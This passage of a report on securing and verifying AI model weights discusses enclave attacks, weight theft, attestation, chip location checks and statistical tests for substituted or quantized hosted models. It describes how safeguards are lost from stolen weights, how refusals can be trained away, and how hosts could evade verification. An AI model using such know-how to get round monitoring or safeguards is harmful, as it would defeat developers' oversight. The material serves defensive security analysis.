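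Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google reported another attack, DDRop, in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP as the affected products. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and equipment costing less than $200. On Intel TDX, the researchers could read protected memory and falsify the measurement that a machine uses to prove it started in a trusted state.

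Enclave vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks from their guarantees. Most attackers are remote, and enclaves still make their attacks much harder. Data centres also have guards and locked doors. But model owners often use an enclave because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. For these products, "the operator cannot read the weights" means that the operator can't read them without tampering with the hardware.

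This also leaves a gap in the plan for SL4 and SL5, which call for enclaves that resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD say theirs are not built for that. NVIDIA, in its white paper, promises protection against "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones. A developer who wants the higher levels therefore has to protect the hardware with guarded rooms, inspections and vetted staff. That may be feasible in the developer's own data centre, but it is much harder when the chips are on a customer's premises, which is one of the uses confidential computing was supposed to make possible.

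### One copy leaves the enclave

Suppose a single unencrypted copy of the weights leaks, by any means. The original keeps running in its enclave as before, and the leaked copy is bit-for-bit identical to it.

| Safeguard | The copy outside | The copy still in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Learned refusals | Present until someone trains them away | Unchanged |
| Missing knowledge | Missing until someone supplies it | Unchanged |
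| Watermark in the weights | Present, though further training weakens it | Unchanged |
| Watermark in the sampling code | Gone | Unchanged |
| Filters, logs and account bans | Gone | Unchanged |
| Proof that only the approved program runs the model | Gone | Unchanged |
| The owner's power to withhold the key | Gone | Unchanged |
| Privacy of the users' messages | Up to whoever runs it | Unchanged |
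| Confidentiality of the weights | Gone | Gone |

When someone steals a model's weights, any safeguards outside the weights are lost at once. The thief effectively has an open-weight model, and its learned safeguards are no harder to remove than those of any other open-weight model.

The last row differs from the others because confidentiality is a property of the information, not of a particular copy. Even if the owner changes every key and rebuilds every enclave, the weights inside will still match the thief's copy. The owner would have to train a new model to have secret weights again. The theft also makes the original somewhat easier to attack, even though the original hasn't changed. The thief can study the stolen copy at leisure, and a prompt that gets past its refusals will probably get past the original's too.

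Stealing the weights does not directly harm users of the original model, because their conversations are not in the weights unless the developer trained on them. Even if all the weights in an enclave are stolen, users' conversations may remain private.

A thief who gets only the encrypted file can't read the weights without the key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief can store the file and wait for the key to leak or for advances in codebreaking. Encrypting the weights again with a stronger method wouldn't protect the stolen copy. How much the risk matters depends on how long the model stays dangerous or valuable.

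### An emulated enclave

An exact emulator of a protected GPU could load the approved program, compute the correct measurement $m$, and create its own pair of keys.

But the emulator can't produce the signature $\text{Sign}_s(m, p)$, because the secret key $s$ exists only inside real hardware. An emulator reproduces the design shared by every chip of a given model, but each chip has a different secret key, which no description of the design contains. The key server therefore refuses the request, and the emulator can't decrypt the file.

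Replaying an old signature from a genuine chip doesn't help an emulator either. That signature covers the genuine enclave's public key, so the server encrypts its reply for that enclave, and the emulator doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt it. If the emulator substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer matches.

The refusal matters for safety because the operator of an emulator can pause it and read all of its memory. Without the signature, a key server could not distinguish between a chip that hides the weights and a program that displays them. Testing the model's answers would not help, because the model gives the same answers on both.

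This security depends entirely on $s$ staying secret, and it may not, since the TEE.fail researchers recovered attestation keys from real machines. Anyone with such a key can put a mathematically valid signature on a statement for a machine that protects nothing. The remaining defence is for the vendor to discover the leak and cancel the key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* (ksayid) describes how a verifier checks each certificate against NVIDIA's revocation service before trusting a GPU, but that service can only list keys that NVIDIA knows are compromised.

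Attestation also does not stop someone who already has the weights from running the model. It works by giving another party a reason to withhold something, such as a key or a user's message. The thief in the previous example needs nothing from the key server, so the stolen copy can run without a signature on any machine, including an emulator.

### Safeguards tied to particular chips

A developer can use attestation to restrict a model to certain chips by having the key server release the decryption key only to GPUs on a list. The restriction is in the key server's rules, not in the weights, so it works only while no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, and it can't apply to an open-weight model.

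The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can send them through other countries, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the office responsible for enforcement has too few resources to track them. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would give exporters 180 days to comply and require them to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, and stronger protections would follow later. A House draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce set standards for such mechanisms.

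One method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after $t$ seconds comes from a chip at most

$$\frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. For a delay of 10 milliseconds, that is 1,500 kilometres. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the bill, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The server also has to know which chip replied, so a secure version needs a secret key in the hardware, as attestation does.

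A location check does not show what a chip is running. A GPU in an approved country would pass even if it ran a model whose refusals someone had trained away. The bill could make it harder for some groups to get computing power, but it would not build a model's safeguards into the hardware.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it isn't meant to control chips remotely. NVIDIA has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes doesn't ban mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as kill switches; it says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* them. Either way, the bill would not require chipmakers to build hardware that blocks unapproved models.

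The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in late March 2026, according to NBC News. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to include it in an amendment to the annual defence policy bill, though the outcome was still uncertain. Any version that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

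## Checking that the deployed copy is the one that was tested

Customers may not get the system that a safety report describes, so someone has to show that the results still apply. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial service is running the tested model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the report. Only Anthropic identified the tested version by a name that customers can also request, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. The model behind a name may also change. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months.

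It also matters whether the testers measured the model itself or the service that provides it. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models on identical biology prompts and found refusal rates that differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. Much of the difference came from Anthropic's API, where nearly all the refusals carried the same policy code. The researchers therefore attribute it more to the way customers reach the model than to the weights. We could infer little from such a result about how the same weights would behave on another company's servers.

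| Check | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing the weights | The file, or a host trusted to report its hash | Any changed bit in the file | A different engine, chat format, system prompt or filter |
| Attestation | Suitable chips and a list of approved hashes | Changes to any software or file the chip measures | Anything left out of the measurement, and compromised hardware |
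| Comparing outputs statistically | Reference replies and often a few hundred new ones | A different model, and sometimes coarse rounding | Changes that rarely affect the chosen prompts |
| Recomputing outputs | The weights, and usually the random seed | Four-bit rounding, wrong settings and some bugs | Anything the host does only on other requests |
| Repeating the safety tests | Suitable prompts and a reliable judge | A change in the tested behaviour, whatever its cause | Small or rare changes, and untested behaviour |

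Only repeating the safety tests measures safety directly. The other checks look for changes in the system, which may or may not affect safety.

### Hashes and signed results

Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that did this. A customer still has to trust the host to run the version it names.

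A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the software around the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside software that turns them into research agents. Adding one such system, DrugAgent, wouldn't change the hash, but it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded within three attempts by 70 points and lowered accuracy on a science test by 34 points.

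A quantized copy always fails a hash comparison with the original, so it needs its own safety tests and its own published hash.

Attestation can link a model's test results to the replies it later gives users. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which an auditor runs the safety benchmark inside a secure enclave, which publishes the scores with hashes of the weights and the test code. Users later receive signed statements showing that they are talking to the audited model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public list of approved hashes that also covers the prompt template and the runtime software. Checking against this list would catch many changes that a hash of the weights alone misses, as long as the enclave is secure.

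### Comparing replies

Most customers have only the text. The test in *Model Equality Testing* compares replies from a host with replies from a trusted copy, by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt agree. Let $S_{PP}$ be the average agreement between two trusted replies, $S_{QQ}$ between two of the host's, and $S_{PQ}$ between one of each. The test statistic estimates

$$S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}.$$

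Suppose every reply is one word, either "yes" or "no". The trusted copy outputs "yes" 90 percent of the time, and the host's copy outputs "yes" 70 percent of the time. The three averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, so the result is 0.08. If the two copies gave the same probabilities, the result would be zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. In other words, it typically detected the change about three times in four. In the 2024 audit, it flagged 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Some were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. They disclosed this and say that the company did not see the results before publication.)

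The same method did worse in later tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model on different software, so a flagged host may be running the right model on different software.

TokenRhythm Technologies tried to allow for such differences in *API-TAIL* (2026). Its method measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, then picks the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes the effect of settings that shift every reply. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely and compares the count with what honest hosts might produce under 16 to 19 different settings. In 13 of 16 cases, the method had at least a 69 percent chance, with 200 requests, of detecting a host that answered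 a tenth of requests with another model. In one case, though, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest endpoints. Two older tests, calibrated on the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutions they were compared on.

TokenRhythm counted hosts as honest even if they advertised eight-bit weights, and it accepted different levels of precision. A host can therefore pass the test while serving a rounded copy of the model that nobody has tested for refusals.

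A test aimed at rounding needs suitable prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed as

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that get the rounded model, $q$ is the chance that one of its replies gives it away, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing it. For a small Qwen model and a prompt that allowed varied answers, $q$ was 0.42. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that means about 72 queries. On a prompt with more predictable answers, $q$ was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05, so the rounding was close to undetectable.

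Whole-model substitution is easier to detect. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on questions at the limits of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, however, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of raising none.

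An outsider without the weights can still check whether a service has changed over time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two next tokens are tied as the most likely, because a slight change in the model then visibly changes the output. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some services report, and detected one change to xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025 and three to a DeepSeek model on Fireworks between June and December. After such a change, an old safety result may no longer apply. If no change is detected, that shows only that the service has stayed the same since monitoring began, which may have been after the developer's safety tests.

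### Recomputing the reply

An auditor who has the weights can check individual tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that many engines sample by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each logit $\ell_i$ and taking the highest total. If the host and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same $g_i$. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy and calculates, for each token $c$ that the host chose,

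$$\max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c).$$

The gap is zero when the trusted copy would have chosen the same token. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 is hard to explain that way. Between honest setups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

Averaged over 300 tokens, this score separated four-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. Eight-bit rounding of the stored attention results usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the host also sends compressed activations, two tokens are enough to detect a four-bit model. But matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

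The auditor still has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one Qwen model, an honest engine differed from the reference about as much as the eight-bit setting did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. *EigenAI* (2026) avoids that decision by requiring two runs to match bit for bit, but a single bit of numerical drift then makes an honest host fail the check.

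The auditor doesn't need a seed at temperature zero, so anyone can spot-check a host of an open-weight model today. This works well for catching honest mistakes. But a dishonest host could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures, so checking ordinary traffic requires the host to share its seeds and sampling method.

Random audits can work even when a single check is unlikely to detect a change to the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the chance of detecting eight-bit rounding from one request was between 1.3 and 10.3 percent, with one false alarm per 100,000 honest requests. At 1.3 percent, an auditor needs about 230 requests for a 95 percent chance of at least one detection. If the host rounds the model for only a tenth of requests, the auditor needs about 2,300.

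Customers of closed models can't recompute anything. One alternative is a cryptographic proof, which lets a company show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the company publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, and later proves that randomly chosen parts of a calculation fit that commitment. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work needed for a proof by about 6.6. Proving one response took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The proof has no bearing on safety unless the testers used the model behind the same commitment.

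### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check other companies' copies, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot began by comparing how hosted copies of its Kimi K2 model used software tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends the official prompts to a host and checks whether its copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. EvalScope uses 2,000 prompts, half of the full set, and a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary calls. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity. Even a perfect copy could score below 100 percent, because the model's replies are partly random.

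Some of these problems were unrelated to the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template for best results with vLLM's engine. Moonshot also traced many complaints about a later model, K2 Thinking, to wrong sampling settings.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that the company released with Kimi K2.6. They cover sampling settings, image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant partly to expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results, though it competes with those hosts by selling access to Kimi.

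None of the six checks measures refusals. A host could match Moonshot's scores with a copy that had lost many of the original model's refusals, much as Kadadekar's quantized models kept their quality scores. A basic refusal test would take little work compared with the existing checks.

### How many safety tests are enough

Suppose the original model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and a tester wants to know whether a copy's rate has dropped to 85 percent. With $p_1 = 0.95$, $p_2 = 0.85$ and their average $\bar p = 0.90$, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

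$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 140.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The formula assumes two independent samples, but testing both versions on the same prompts usually requires fewer prompts. If the copy loses 12 refusals per 100 prompts and gains two, about 110 prompts are enough. The calculation has to include the gains because even Kaya's eight-bit copies changed labels in both directions.

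Detecting a smaller drop in the refusal rate takes far more prompts, about 2,200 per version for a fall from 95 to 93 percent. If a host sends a tenth of its requests to a copy that refuses 85 percent, the overall rate falls only to 94 percent, and detecting that takes about 8,200 prompts per version. Comparing outputs may reveal such a substitution with a few hundred requests, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

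A result of "no significant difference" from 140 prompts is weak evidence that the copy is safe. The test would miss a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 90 percent about two times in three. A tester who wants to show that refusals fell by less than 2 points needs a test designed for that purpose. If the true rates are equal, such a test needs about 1,470 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of success, again with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a copy that is 2 points worse.

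Rare failures are harder still. If a copy fails on a share $p$ of requests, it gets through $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

tests and no failures. This is a demanding standard even for a good copy. One that fails once in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, would still fail the test more than three times in four. The judge has to be very accurate too, because one that wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 replies would produce about 30 false reports. And the result applies only to requests like those in the test, whereas an attacker can look for unusual ones.

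### When a changed model needs new tests

The main European guidance is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission describes it as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its definition of a model includes different versions, such as those with further training, other tools or different safeguards, but its examples don't include quantized or distilled versions.

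Developers who sign the code must update their safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, developers must complete the new report and a full risk assessment "before the change is made available on the market".

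That could cover a quantized copy that refuses much less often, but the developer may not discover the change without testing for it. The code also requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points that developers choose and justify. A developer could choose to run them whenever it adopts a new number format.

A model can qualify for lighter treatment, including an exemption from outside evaluation, if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, but a quantized or distilled copy that is slightly less capable could meet the condition even if it also refuses less often. The developer must also leave a margin for uncertainty and know of no difference in tendencies or safeguards likely to raise the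 risk materially, but these conditions protect against lost refusals only if someone has checked for them.

The developer also needs to know the older model in detail, which includes having access to its weights if another company made it. A company that distilled a rival's closed model using only its replies therefore couldn't use that model's safety assessment in this way.

The code lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation but gives no numbers. Hosts that round someone else's open-weight model are a harder case. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Commission's separate guidelines suggest a computing-power threshold for when a modification counts as substantial, which applies mainly to further training. Rounding a finished model takes very little computing power, so it would presumably fall below the threshold however much it changed the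 model's refusals.

Abraham and Bucknall write that most governance frameworks are similarly vague about when a change to a deployed model requires disclosure or new tests. They propose a full re-evaluation whenever refusals change significantly on a fixed set of prompts, and updated documentation when other behaviour drifts past a threshold. Companies would also have to disclose any change to parts of the service such as the system prompt, filters or tokenizer. That list doesn't include number format, so a host could round a model's numbers without telling anyone unless its measured behaviour changed enough to trigger the other requirements. Disclosure of the format would be easy to require, since Together AI already publishes the formats it uses.
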